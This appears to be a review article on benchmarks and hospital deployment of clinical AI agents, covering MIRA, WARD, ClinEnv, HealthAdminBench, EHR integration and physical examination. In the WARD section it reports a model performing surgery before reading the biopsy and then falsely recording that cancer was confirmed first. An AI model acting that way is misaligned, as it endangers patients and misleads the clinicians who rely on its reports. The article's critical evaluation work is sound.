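Another objection concerned the drugs patients already took at home. In the first version, the agent listed 94.6% of them correctly and the doctors 5.1%. The agent had instructions to list every drug, while doctors often wrote "continue home meds", as they would at work. The scoring counted this as listing no drugs. After the researchers gave credit for the phrase, the new board-certified group differed from the record in 11.5% of decisions. The original gap was mostly due to the doctors not typing out the list. A full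 list is still useful, because somebody has to enter it eventually, but doctors who leave it for later haven't made a clinical mistake.

The referees also pointed out that GPT-4o was grading an agent built on GPT-4o, so the researchers had a physician regrade samples without knowing which answers came from the agent. The physician agreed with the automatic grader on 96.5% of diagnoses and 94.5% of judgements about guidelines, and there was no sign that the automatic grader favoured either side. The review also led to the prescription checks, the 80 admission cases, the variations in the patient and a penalty for requesting unnecessary procedures. These changes make the published article much stronger evidence than the first version.

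Some objections still apply. One referee called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" and, even after the new checks, thought only a trial with real patients could fully remove the problem. The same referee considered a safety check of about 56 cases limited for an autonomous agent. The researchers later analyzed duplicate entries in the lists of home drugs, but the physician's full review still covers 56 patients.

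Another referee suggested that a clinician play the hospital and introduce delays, shortages and unexpected results. The researchers replied that this would be a separate study. They also declined to ask the doctors how realistic the sandbox had been, saying that too much time had passed for reliable answers. They argued that the doctors had successfully completed the cases, which was implicit evidence of realism. That argument is weak, since people can complete a very artificial task.

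None of the comparison doctors was a certified emergency specialist. The researchers reasonably explain that Germany has no such certification, but the comparison provides little evidence about countries where emergency specialists treat these patients. The records also come from a single hospital. Researchers who register can access them, so some may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating the scores as a possible upper limit.

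MIRA's larger number of blood tests is easier to defend. Blood tests are cheap, and MIRA still ordered only about half as many as the real patients had. It also requested slightly fewer scans than the doctors. However, unneeded tests can produce misleading results that lead to further tests, and the sandbox doesn't simulate that.

One referee, a surgeon, questioned the idea of an agent that handles a case from start to finish. The surgeon saw more use in agents that do parts of the work, such as ordering drugs and tests, and would welcome help with the paperwork for an operation but not with the decision to operate. Ferber and colleagues also expect hospitals to begin with narrow tasks that a physician reviews, such as listing the drugs a patient takes at home or drafting requests to other departments.

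### Tests that nobody did

A sandbox built from past records can't supply the result of a test that the original doctors never ordered. In MIRA's sandbox, such a request returns "N/A". One referee criticised this as unrealistic, and the researchers defended it as a safeguard. A language model could invent a plausible result, but it would have to account for all the patient's diseases and drugs, and some patients took more than 30 drugs. The researchers also argued that real doctors sometimes have to manage without a test result because a machine has broken down or a sample is damaged.

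It is probably right not to invent results. But the gaps in a record reflect what the original doctors suspected, whereas a broken machine is unavailable whatever disease the patient has. If a scan of the abdomen is available and a scan of the chest isn't, that hints at where the problem lies, and an agent could benefit without reasoning well. If an agent sensibly investigates a possibility the original doctors overlooked, it will get no result, and the sandbox can't show whether it was right.

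The same limit applies to treatment. If the woman with low potassium were a case in MIRA's sandbox, the agent could order potassium tablets for her and then request another potassium level. But the sandbox keeps only the first result of each test from the first 24 hours, so at best it would return the original 3.2, whatever dose the agent had chosen. The sandbox therefore can't test how well the agent monitors a patient and adjusts treatment.

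### WARD: following a patient for longer

*Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called WARD, which follows 40 real patients, 35 of them with cancer, through 95 hospital stays. The researchers chose cases with many linked decisions, such as surgery that must wait for a biopsy result, and set 240 checkpoints, each at a moment when something important changed.

In the main part of WARD, the model doesn't have to search or act. At each checkpoint it receives everything in the record up to that time. It then lists the important evidence, the patient's current problems and the next actions, among other things. The score for each list is its F1, which combines two proportions: how many of the model's items are in the reference list, and how many of the reference items the model found. The formula is:

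F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + extra items + missed items)

Suppose the reference list for the woman with low potassium had four actions: give 24 mmol of potassium by mouth twice today, check magnesium, review the diuretic, and repeat the potassium test tomorrow. A model suggests five: give potassium by mouth, check magnesium, repeat the potassium test tomorrow, record a heart tracing, and ask whether she has been vomiting. The potassium suggestion fails because it has no dose and WARD gives no credit for partial matches. The model's list therefore has two matches, three extra actions and two missed ones, for an F1 of 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. Crediting the potassium suggestion would raise the score to 67%. The heart tracing and the question about vomiting lower the score even though both are sensible.

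Ding and colleagues tested 15 models, but three, all specialised medical models, never produced an answer in the required format. Among the other 12, the median F1 was 48.4% for recognising evidence, 17.7% for describing the patient's state and 11.8% for choosing the next actions. The best score for next actions was 25.0%, from GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers conclude that models often identify the relevant facts but fail to act on them.

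Part of this drop comes from the scoring. A model identifies evidence by copying labels from the list of records it is given, and software checks whether each label and role match the reference. To propose an action, the model has to write a sentence that means the same as the reference in every important detail. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and 20 physicians reviewed them. There were 823 actions both before and after the review, so the physicians may have corrected GPT-4o's suggestions more often than they added their own.

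Three physicians completed 50 of the checkpoints with the same information, answer format and scoring as the models. They averaged 35.0% for next actions, against 15.8% for nine models on the same checkpoints. Because the scoring is strict, even a good doctor scores far below 100%, and a model's 15.8% doesn't mean that 84% of its suggestions were wrong. But the doctors scored more than twice as high under the same rules, which is good evidence that the models were worse at choosing actions. Three doctors are a small sample, though, and their individual scores ranged from 27.4% to 43.2%.

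Some failures were obvious without scoring. Qwen3-14B, a small model, correctly summarised two laboratory reports on cells from a patient's thyroid and lymph nodes, but wrote in the same answer that the patient was still waiting for them.

### Acting in WARD

In the second part of WARD, four models managed ten of the cases themselves, nine involving breast surgery and one thyroid surgery. They could question the patient, read records, order tests, perform procedures and start treatment, usually with a limit of 40 actions. An action advanced the case if it matched a step in the real patient's care and every step required before it was complete.

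Only 138 of the 1,204 actions, or 11.46%, advanced a case. Another 53% were valid, but the record had no result for the sandbox to release. A further 28% came before a required step, and 8% made no further progress, for example because the step was already complete. One of the 40 attempts reached the end of the case. A scripted solution finished all ten cases within the action limit, so the cases could be completed. Raising the limit to 60 actions didn't help the models.

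The 11.46% doesn't measure how many actions were clinically sensible. Clinicians reviewed five failed attempts and judged that 24 of the 168 actions that hadn't advanced the case were reasonable. Technical problems ended 13 of the 40 attempts early, including nine by Gemini 3.6 Flash, which kept producing invalid commands.

In one case, a 69-year-old woman had a lump in her breast. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to perform a biopsy, but the sandbox returned a message that earlier steps were incomplete, without listing them. The model worked out what was missing, performed the biopsy and learned that the lump was cancer. It then ordered tests for hormone receptors and HER2, a protein that some breast cancers produce in excess. Doctors normally use these tests to choose treatment, but the sandbox had no result to release, so the order didn't count as progress. This is the same limit as MIRA's "N/A". The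 model's later behaviour is harder to excuse, because it immediately repeated the identical order and later looked for the report of an operation that hadn't taken place. None of its last 31 actions advanced the case.

Two senior clinicians also rated every attempt from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had produced it. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.4, where 4 means mixed but adequate care, and the other three models averaged between 2.3 and 3.1. These ratings don't depend on matching the original doctors' steps, so they are better evidence of poor case management than the 11.46% figure. In one attempt that would have been dangerous in a hospital, GPT-5.6 Terra performed cancer surgery before reading the biopsy report, then wrote that cancer had been confirmed before the surgery.

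### ClinEnv: is missing information the problem?

An agent could choose the wrong action because it reasons badly or because it never found the facts it needed. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CLINENV*, tried to separate these causes by scoring both the information a model gathered and the decisions it made. Their sandbox, ClinEnv, contains 3,509 admissions from the same Boston hospital as MIRA's cases, divided into 9,297 decision points. The model can question four language models playing the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and an archive of earlier hospital stays.

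ClinEnv is easier than WARD in some ways. It specifies how many diagnoses, drugs or procedures the model should submit, and it gives partial credit for a drug related to the one the real doctors chose. After each decision, it shows the model what those doctors did, so an early mistake doesn't carry over into the rest of the case.

The best of seven models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.31 out of 1 overall. It scored 0.51 when it only had to give the final diagnoses, but 0.17 when it had to choose drugs or procedures. Its treatment score fell from 0.21 at the first decision point to below 0.03 by the fourth. Meanwhile, the share of key facts it collected stayed near 45%, even as its questions rose from about four to more than fifty per decision. Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning late in the case, not access to information, limits performance.

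Their evidence supports part of this conclusion. The model collected a similar share of the facts throughout, so a worse search probably doesn't explain the fall. Across all decisions, collecting more facts was barely correlated with better decisions. But GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the key facts, including three-quarters of those from the laboratory, and one missing result can change a treatment. ClinEnv also has a mode that gives the model the record without requiring it to ask questions, and comparing the two modes would test the claim more directly. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison on short, tidy records and found that models performed only slightly worse when they had to search, which fits Lu and colleagues' view.

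Low scores for treatment may also reflect how hard it is to guess what a particular doctor did. In one of the researchers' sample cases, a woman has chest pain and anaemia, and the last decision is to start tramadol, an opioid painkiller, for pain in her ribs. Under the scoring rules, proposing oxycodone, another opioid, would earn 0.6. The information for the first decision already lists tramadol among her drugs. A model that therefore proposed adjusting the dose would score zero, because "adjust" doesn't match "start". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable alternative can count as a miss, but argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models. It does make the low scores weaker evidence of bad reasoning.

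ClinEnv also has a problem with tests that the real patient never had. It returns no result for them and counts their cost as waste. These tests made up 60% to 73% of the laboratory requests from the four open models, against 11% to 19% for the three GPT models. Such a large difference probably reflects poor choices by the open models, but some of the tests counted as waste may have been medically sound.

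### Why MIRA and WARD point different ways

MIRA, which used GPT-4o, beat doctors, while much newer models did worse than doctors on WARD. The tests differ in their tasks, their scoring and how much of a patient's care they cover.

| | MIRA | WARD | ClinEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Emergency patients with one of eight conditions | Mostly cancer patients, chosen for complex decisions | A broad range of hospital patients |
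| Time covered | First 24 hours | One to ten hospital stays | One hospital stay |
| Main score | One diagnosis, right or wrong | Lists of evidence, problems and actions | Diagnoses, drugs and procedures |
| Main result | 88.9% correct | Median F1 of 11.8% for next actions | Best overall score of 0.31 |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because MIRA's headline score is for diagnosis and WARD's lowest is for choosing actions. When Ferber and colleagues compared MIRA's requests with those of the original doctors, it matched only 51% to 56% of the blood tests, scans and procedures. Those figures are still far above WARD's, but the cases differ. Appendicitis usually leads to the same operation, whereas a cancer patient's next step depends on many earlier ones. In ClinEnv, where the same model makes both kinds of decision, its diagnoses also scored much higher than its treatments.

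The doctors' tasks also differed. In MIRA's sandbox, they had to collect every fact by typing questions and ticking boxes, and they collected fewer test results than the agent. In WARD, the researchers gave them the record. MIRA's advantage may have come largely from thorough questioning, which matters less when someone has already gathered the facts. If so, MIRA would be useful at the start of a case, provided real patients answer as helpfully as simulated ones.

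The difference in time span probably matters most. MIRA can finish a case without having to revise a decision, because its work ends when the patient is admitted. In WARD, new results keep arriving, and the model has to update its view of the patient while keeping what is still true. The median model lost 38% of the relevant evidence it had correctly identified at the previous checkpoint. Each checkpoint was a fresh request with the full record attached, so the evidence was still available, but the model no longer picked it out from the longer text.

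## Connecting an agent to a working hospital

In a sandbox, nobody but the agent edits the record, and the server doesn't go down. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which presents a method for building imitation software from screen recordings, points out that researchers seldom get to test on real hospital systems because the software is proprietary and the records are confidential. Three developers dominate the US market for record systems, but each hospital configures the product differently, so even a perfect copy of one hospital's system could be a poor guide to another's.

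### The potassium order on a live system

Suppose the agent has correctly decided to give the woman with low potassium 24 mmol by mouth. Before it can order the dose, it needs permission to use the hospital's record system. Outside software often gets this through SMART on FHIR, a standard for authorising access to health records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how this works at a Brussels hospital that uses Epic. When a doctor opens the AI assistant, Epic issues a token, a digital pass limited by the doctor's role, the selected patient and the permissions the hospital has given the software. A token could let an agent read the woman's potassium results but not order potassium.

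An agent may have permission to take an action that the hospital's system doesn't support. The FHIR standard doesn't require servers to support every operation, so a system may let outside software read drug orders but not create them. Or it may accept only unsigned orders, which have no effect until a doctor signs them.

The order then has to match an item on the hospital's own order menu. *MedAgentBench* supplied the drug's code, but in a working hospital the agent must find the hospital's code for whichever tablet strength the pharmacy stocks.

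Next, the system may raise an alert, perhaps because the woman also takes a blood pressure drug that raises potassium. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An agent would have to choose which alerts to follow, because many are irrelevant and obeying them all would leave patients untreated, but dismissing them all would remove a safeguard. An order sent through an interface may not trigger the same alerts as one entered on the screen, in which case the agent never has to make that choice.

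A pharmacist then verifies the order and may phone with a question about the woman's kidneys, which somebody has to answer. In *PhysicianBench*, the order would already have passed before this step.

Meanwhile, other people are treating the same patient. If the agent read her drug list at 8:50 and a ward doctor ordered potassium at 8:55, the agent's own potassium order at 9:00 would be for a second dose, although each order is correct by itself. When a program edits an existing entry, FHIR lets it state which version it read, and the server refuses the change if somebody has altered the entry since. But the two potassium orders are separate new entries, so this check wouldn't catch the duplicate. The agent would have to read the drug list again immediately before ordering, and even then someone else could order potassium in the few seconds between.

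Outages create a similar problem. If the connection drops after the agent sends the order but before the server replies, the order may or may not have been saved. Sending it again could double the dose, but not sending it could leave the woman without one. The agent should search for the order first, but it can't do that until the system is back. In a long outage, staff switch to paper, which the agent can't read.

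The record system keeps an audit log of who opened or changed each part of the record. If the agent uses a doctor's access token, the log may show only the doctor's name unless the hospital records the agent separately. Anyone investigating a wrong dose would want to know whether the doctor or the agent chose it, and which version of the model was running.

### Using the interface or the screen

An agent can reach the record by sending structured requests through an interface such as FHIR, or by reading the screen and using a mouse and keyboard as a person would. Structured requests are easier to check automatically and avoid the risk of clicking the wrong button, but they limit the agent to what the vendor has made available through the interface.

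Developers disagree about how much this matters. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports a conference discussion about MCP, the standard for linking models to tools that the Keio hospital study used. Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health called it "just an API", meaning that it inherits any gaps in the functions the record system exposes. Software that operates the record system through its screens can sometimes complete more of a task. Seth Howard, who runs research and development at Epic, argued that a direct connection is usually preferable where one exists, because it is faster and cheaper to run. These positions are compatible, and a hospital might well need both methods.

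Agents also make mistakes when operating software on a screen. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests them on imitations of a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service, built after more than 100 hours of observing administrative work. Its 135 tasks include asking an insurer to approve treatment in advance (prior authorisation), appealing against refused claims and sending documents to equipment suppliers. An agent completes a task only if it passes every check, and each task has 12.6 checks on average.

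Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 36.3%, and GPT-5.4 passed the most individual checks, 82.8%. An agent that passed 82.8% of the checks would complete only about 9% of the tasks if its failures were spread randomly across them. Opus completed four times that share without passing more checks than GPT-5.4, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks. Many failures occurred when an agent had to move documents or data between systems, for example by downloading a clinical note and attaching it to an insurer's form.

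Training an open model on 100 tasks raised its completion rate on unseen tasks by 23 percentage points, putting it 14 points ahead of the best commercial agent. The low scores therefore partly reflect a lack of training on this kind of software, and models released since April 2026 probably do better anyway.

Bedi and colleagues left out security codes, CAPTCHAs and session timeouts to study the work itself, but all three are common in hospitals. An agent that fills in a form perfectly still has to notice if its session ended before it pressed "submit".

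### The wrong patient

An order can have every field filled in correctly and still belong to another patient. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* tested whether agents notice signs of such a mix-up, using emergency department records from a public database. Each agent received ten visit records from one patient and had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record. It could enter "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure, or leave the entry out.

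The researchers then altered one of the ten visits by replacing the whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number (the hospital's identifier for the patient), or shifting the patient's age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls across the clean and altered batches.

In most runs, the agents copied another patient's diagnosis into the record without comment. GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped headers in 17.4% of runs and never detected the subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, flagged 4.4% of the swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, though it left out entries in 12.6% of cases.

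The number of tool calls makes these rates precise, but they all come from one narrow task. The agents were told to copy codes, and a human clerk given the same job might not compare the headers either. A difference in age between visits may only mean that the patient had a birthday. The models are also old, and a current model instructed to check identity might do far better.

Hospitals also shouldn't need a language model for most of this. Ordinary software can compare two record numbers exactly, every time, and stop the agent if they differ. A token restricted to one patient is a stronger safeguard because it prevents the agent from requesting anyone else's data.

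Neither safeguard catches every error. If the doctor has opened the wrong chart, the token is for the wrong patient and all the numbers match. If somebody has filed another patient's letter in the woman's chart, the entry may have her number but describe a different person. To catch that, a reader has to notice that the details don't fit, which these agents failed to do. Scanning the wristband lets the nurse check that the tablets go to the patient named in the order, but not that the order was meant for her.

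### Many tasks at once

Most tests give an agent one case at a time, but a hospital ward produces requests all day. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on between 5 and 80 tasks at once. The tasks were a mix of finding research abstracts, extracting facts from discharge notes and calculating doses. Each had one correct answer, which the agent had to match exactly.

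When a single agent handled the whole batch, its accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a controlling program, the orchestrator, passed each task to a separate agent with one tool, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, dropped from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent but stayed above 91% at every batch size with the orchestrator.

Klang and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, since a single agent has to carry all the unrelated tasks and results in its working text. For GPT-4.1-mini with 80 tasks, that text was 3.9 million tokens long, compared with 60,000 when the tasks were separate. The single agent finished 5 tasks in a third of the time that dividing the work took, but needed nearly three times as long for 80.

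The fall to 16.6% is partly due to the two weakest models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, which often returned no readable answer for large batches. All four models were small or old, and no hospital has to put 80 unrelated jobs into one request. But Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, also did worse on *HealthAgentBench* when it got all the questions at once, and its successor avoided this by dividing the work in much the same way.

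So engineers seem able to largely design out this fault, at least when the tasks are independent, but tasks about one patient often depend on each other. If one agent handles the woman's potassium and another her diuretic, each needs to know what the other has ordered. The experiment had no tasks of that kind. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on medical systems made of several agents, each of which rarely invented facts by itself. When the agents were linked in a chain, the rate of invented facts approached 14%, because later agents filled the gaps that earlier ones had left.

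### What happened when hospitals computerised ordering

Hospitals went through a related change when they replaced handwritten orders with computerised order entry, which prevented some kinds of harm. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Bates and colleagues (1998) found that serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55% after the hospital introduced computerised entry. The system offered standard doses, required complete orders and removed the need to read handwriting.

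Computerized order entry also created new errors. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel et al., 2005) used surveys, interviews and observation of staff at a teaching hospital to identify 22 ways in which the ordering system made mistakes more likely. For example, the screen showed the tablet strengths the pharmacy stocked. If the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets of a drug that patients usually take in doses of 20 or 30 mg, a doctor who didn't know the drug might assume that 10 mg was the normal dose. Doctors might also need as many as 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs, and the patient's name didn't appear on every screen.

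The study relied heavily on staff reports and didn't measure how many patients were harmed. The software is also long out of date. But the errors came from how a competent doctor and a working computer interacted, so a test of either alone would have missed them. An agent that operates the screen would see the same misleading list of tablets.

Han and colleagues (2005) reported a rise in deaths in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*. They studied 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals to the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. In the 13 months before the hospital introduced the system, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months after, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were about three times as high with the new system.

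The researchers described several ways the system could have delayed treatment. Staff had previously ordered drugs while a sick child was still on the way, but the software didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. An order that took seconds on paper took a minute or two on the computer, which kept a doctor or nurse away from the bedside. When a pharmacist opened a child's orders to process one, the doctors couldn't add others.

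The study compared two periods at one hospital, without a control group, and the hospital had changed other things at the same time, such as where it kept its drugs, so the software may not have caused the entire rise. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) looked for the same effect in the children's intensive care unit at a Seattle hospital that had installed the same vendor's system. Mortality was 4.2% in the 13 months before and 3.5% in the 13 months after, a difference that chance could easily explain.

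The Seattle and Pittsburgh results could both be right, because the patients and the installation differed. Preparation is one likely reason for the contrast, since Seattle had ready-made sets of orders for intensive care. If so, the same product was safe in one hospital and possibly dangerous in another because of how people set it up and worked with it. An agent could ease one of Pittsburgh's problems by entering orders faster than a doctor can type, but it could also bring the problem back if a doctor had to leave the bedside to approve a queue of orders the agent had drafted.

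### Work that isn't in the record system

Some hospital orders require staff to coordinate with one another, so an agent that only fills in the forms would do only part of the work. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States in late 2025. One participant gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors and administrators passing a series of forms to one another. The researchers add that somebody also has to check the patient's insurance, find out whether a chair is available and coordinate the order with the discharge plan.

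Fifteen tasks in *HealthAdminBench* concern durable medical equipment, the US insurance category that includes wheelchairs. The agent has to download the documents, fax them to the supplier and record that it has done so. The score does not measure whether the equipment arrives before the patient leaves.

Participants also described barriers within the software. An AI executive thought that a vendor's agents work well close to its own data and shouldn't be treated as general tools, though clinical work regularly crosses from one system to another. Another participant said that delays and a poor fit with existing work could block a system even if its technical performance was fine.

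The researchers' main conclusion is that limits on autonomy are structural. Better models alone wouldn't remove them, because doctors remain legally responsible for what happens to the patient. Participants said a human supervises every system they knew of, and one put current systems at "0% autonomous". The participants saw the most promise in administrative work and in tools whose output a clinician reviews. One described software that helps program brain stimulators and cuts the clinician's time from fifteen minutes to five, though the clinician still checks the settings.

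Twenty interviews can identify such barriers but can't show how common they are. The researchers found some participants through referrals, and only a few were practising clinicians. The wheelchair example came from a doctoral student in data science. The statements about autonomy describe the situation in 2025, and pilot programs for prescribing have since begun to test the limit.

### A record assistant across a whole hospital

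Hospitals can already connect an assistant to patient records at scale, as Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels has done. It runs Qwen3-235B, an open model, on its own server, so no patient data leave the hospital. The assistant opens as a chat window inside Epic. It receives the patient's allergies, conditions, drugs and immunisations, along with up to 20 clinical documents, and lists its sources so the doctor can open them. It answers questions and drafts text but doesn't place orders.

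After a month's trial with 28 physicians, the hospital opened it to all its doctors, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, and 561 of them used it at least once a week. Use was wide but fairly light, averaging about 15 conversations per person, and most conversations were a single question.

| First request in the conversation | Share of 14,910 conversations |
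|---|---|
| Find specific information | 36.8% |
| Summarise | 26.5% |
| Write a note | 20.7% |
| Support a clinical decision | 11.0% |
| Other, such as translation | 5.0% |

Griot and colleagues studied whether people would use the assistant, and deliberately didn't measure time saved or effects on patients. The results are good evidence that a hospital can connect a language model to its live records, keep it running and attract regular users, but they provide little evidence about how often it is right. Users rated fewer than 1% of its replies, 90 positively and 100 negatively, and people who rate replies are unlikely to be typical. The researchers doubt that voluntary feedback is enough to supervise such a system, and suggest checking random samples of conversations.

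In comments from the trial, one doctor complained that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology. The hospital hadn't indexed its pathology results correctly in FHIR, so the model never received them. In another reply, the assistant stated that doctors were considering palliative care. The notes didn't mention this, but the doctor said it was true. The assistant also suggested tuberculosis to a team that hadn't thought of it, and the team decided to investigate.

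Before changing models, the hospital tests the new one on MedQA and its own standard tasks, then has selected physicians try it in practice. A physician working with real patients noticed within weeks that pathology reports were missing, which no exam question could have revealed.

### What vendors offer, test and promise

Most products in use so far read, summarise or do administrative work. More than 300 health systems use Epic's record summaries for clinicians and nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* reports Epic's claim that over 85% of its customers use its AI. A hospital could count towards that figure without letting an agent take any action. Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code.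 The early examples at the US health systems Advocate Health and ECU Health automate administrative tasks, according to HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026).

*Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that Amazon's agents can now manage incoming calls from patients, including appointments and prescription requests. Taking a request for a repeat prescription is different from deciding whether to grant it. Oracle estimates that the note-writing function of its clinical agent saved US doctors more than 200,000 hours in just over a year, but that figure doesn't measure whether the notes were right.

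OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announces a connection to Epic that lets ChatGPT find and summarise information in a patient's record. Physicians working with OpenAI judged 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 uses such as reviewing drugs or preparing for a visit. About 40 ratings didn't call the response safe. As with HealthBench, the ratings cover text that a clinician reads before acting, not orders.

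Other projects are still trials. Epic's Ergo Visit gathers information from the record and guides a doctor through an outpatient appointment. When Epic presented it in August 2026, one health system, Ochsner Health in Louisiana, had gone live with it and five physicians elsewhere were piloting it, according to Hughes (2026), in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*. OpenAI is testing agents that operate a computer through its screen with the health companies CVS Health and Cigna and the clinical software makers Abridge and Ambience. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, lists referrals and prior authorisations among the tasks. Agents failed most of the time on this kind of work in *HealthAdminBench* earlier in the year.

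Epic's more ambitious plans are at an earlier stage. It is exploring agents for routine visits, which it hopes will reduce appointment delays during staff shortages (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). In October 2026 it launched Connectors, which let its agents carry out tasks in other companies' software (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*).

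The connection in the other direction matters more for an outside agent that needs to order the woman's potassium. Antonia Papajani, who manages Epic's relations with other companies, said in November 2026 that Epic would build incoming MCP connections in 2027. Deans notes that she gave no release month and didn't specify which clinical functions the connections would open to outside agents.

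## Physical examination and treatment

After the potassium order has passed every check in the hospital's software, somebody still has to go to the woman's bed. The laboratory can diagnose low potassium without anyone examining her, but a nurse has to draw the blood. A rough draw can burst red cells, which release potassium into the sample. The extra potassium may make a low level look normal to an agent that reads only the number.

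Other diagnoses depend much more on physical examination. A doctor's note about a patient with abdominal pain might say "abdomen soft, no guarding". To reach that finding, the doctor presses on each part of the belly, first lightly and then more deeply, while watching the patient's face and feeling whether the muscles tighten. Guarding is a tensing of the muscles to protect inflamed tissue underneath, and it can be a sign that the patient needs an operation. The doctor has to distinguish it from the tensing of someone who is nervous or has just felt a cold hand. A model that reads the note is given the doctor's conclusion, so it doesn't have to do the hardest part, which is examining the patient and interpreting the findings.

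Two doctors examining the same patient may also reach different conclusions. *The interrater variation of ED abdominal examination findings* (2005) compared senior and junior emergency doctors in 122 surveys. They agreed almost perfectly on whether there was a lump, but only moderately on guarding. In *Interexaminer reliability in physical examination of pediatric patients with abdominal pain*, which covered 68 children, agreement on the abdominal signs was worse than moderate. A written case that states "no guarding" presents as fact a finding that doctors might disagree on.

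Text-only tests don't assess whether an AI can perceive the body through touch, sound, sight or images. They also leave out physical tasks, such as giving an injection, inserting a breathing tube, operating, or lifting a patient out of bed. Nor do they test responses to changes as they happen, such as when a vein rolls away from the needle or an artery starts to bleed.

### What examination adds to a diagnosis

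The best-known evidence suggests that a model unable to examine patients would lose fairly little diagnostic accuracy. In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) had physicians at a general outpatient clinic write down a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient, and again after the examination. The researchers compared these with the diagnosis two months later. For 66 of 80 new patients, the letter and history were enough to reach that later diagnosis. The examination helped in seven cases and laboratory tests in another seven.

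Peterson and colleagues (1992) got similar results with 80 outpatients. The history led to the diagnosis in 61, the examination in 10 and tests in 9. The doctors' average confidence in the correct diagnosis rose from 7.1 out of 10 after the history to 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after the tests, so the later steps were useful even when they didn't change the diagnosis. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, found that the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of the 98 patients diagnosed.

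These are good results for systems that only converse, but the design favours the history. Because the history came first, it was credited with every diagnosis it could reach, including those an examination would also have reached. The referral letters could also contain another doctor's findings. Two of Hampton's patients came with heart murmurs that their family doctor had already heard.

Hampton and colleagues also excluded 40 patients whose family doctors had referred them for high blood pressure, because a physical sign had already supplied the diagnosis. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed a third of the clinic's patients from the count. Counting all 40 as diagnosed by examination would raise examination's share from 9% (7 of 80) to 39% (47 of 120).

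The researchers warned against applying their outpatient figures elsewhere, because physical signs may be decisive in emergencies. *Medical history taking and clinical examination in emergency and intensive care medicine* makes the same point. The figures still seem to hold for stable patients who are awake and can talk, but many patients in intensive care can't give a history.

*Physical examination in the care of medical inpatients* looked at 100 people admitted to one doctor's hospital service over 28 days. A physical finding was pivotal to the care of 26 patients, and many of these findings led to urgent surgery or another invasive procedure. The doctor reviewed his own patients' charts, which could have inflated the number, although a panel rejected 11 of the 37 findings he proposed. By contrast, *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical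 Patients* cites research on 243 patients with chest symptoms in which the history gave the right diagnosis in 41% and the examination didn't improve on that. The value of examination evidently varies with the complaint.

*The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine* (Verghese and McGee, 2025) lists Parkinson's disease and many skin conditions among the diseases that doctors diagnose by physical examination. In other cases, examination can be better than a scan. Sudden dizziness usually comes from the inner ear, but in a few patients the cause is a stroke. To tell the two apart, doctors can check three eye movements, one of them by turning the patient's head quickly and watching whether the eyes stay on their target. AHRQ PSNet reports that in 185 dizzy patients, these signs ruled out stroke more accurately than the first MRI scan.

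A sign's likelihood ratio, the usual measure of its strength, is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Multiplying the odds of disease before the examination by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. For the eye signs, the ratio is 0.01 if all three are absent and 17.2 if any is present. If a quarter of the dizzy patients in an emergency department were having strokes, a patient's odds of stroke before the examination would be 1 to 3. They would fall to 1 to 300 (a probability of about 0.3%) if all three signs were absent, and rise to 17.2 to 3 (85%) if any were present.

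Verghese, Charlton and colleagues collected 208 accounts of examination errors from physicians for *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (2015). In 63% of them, nobody had done the relevant examination. In 14%, the doctor found the sign but misinterpreted it, and in 11% the doctor missed the sign or didn't look for it. Diagnosis was late or missed in 76% of the cases, and treatment was late or never given in 42%.

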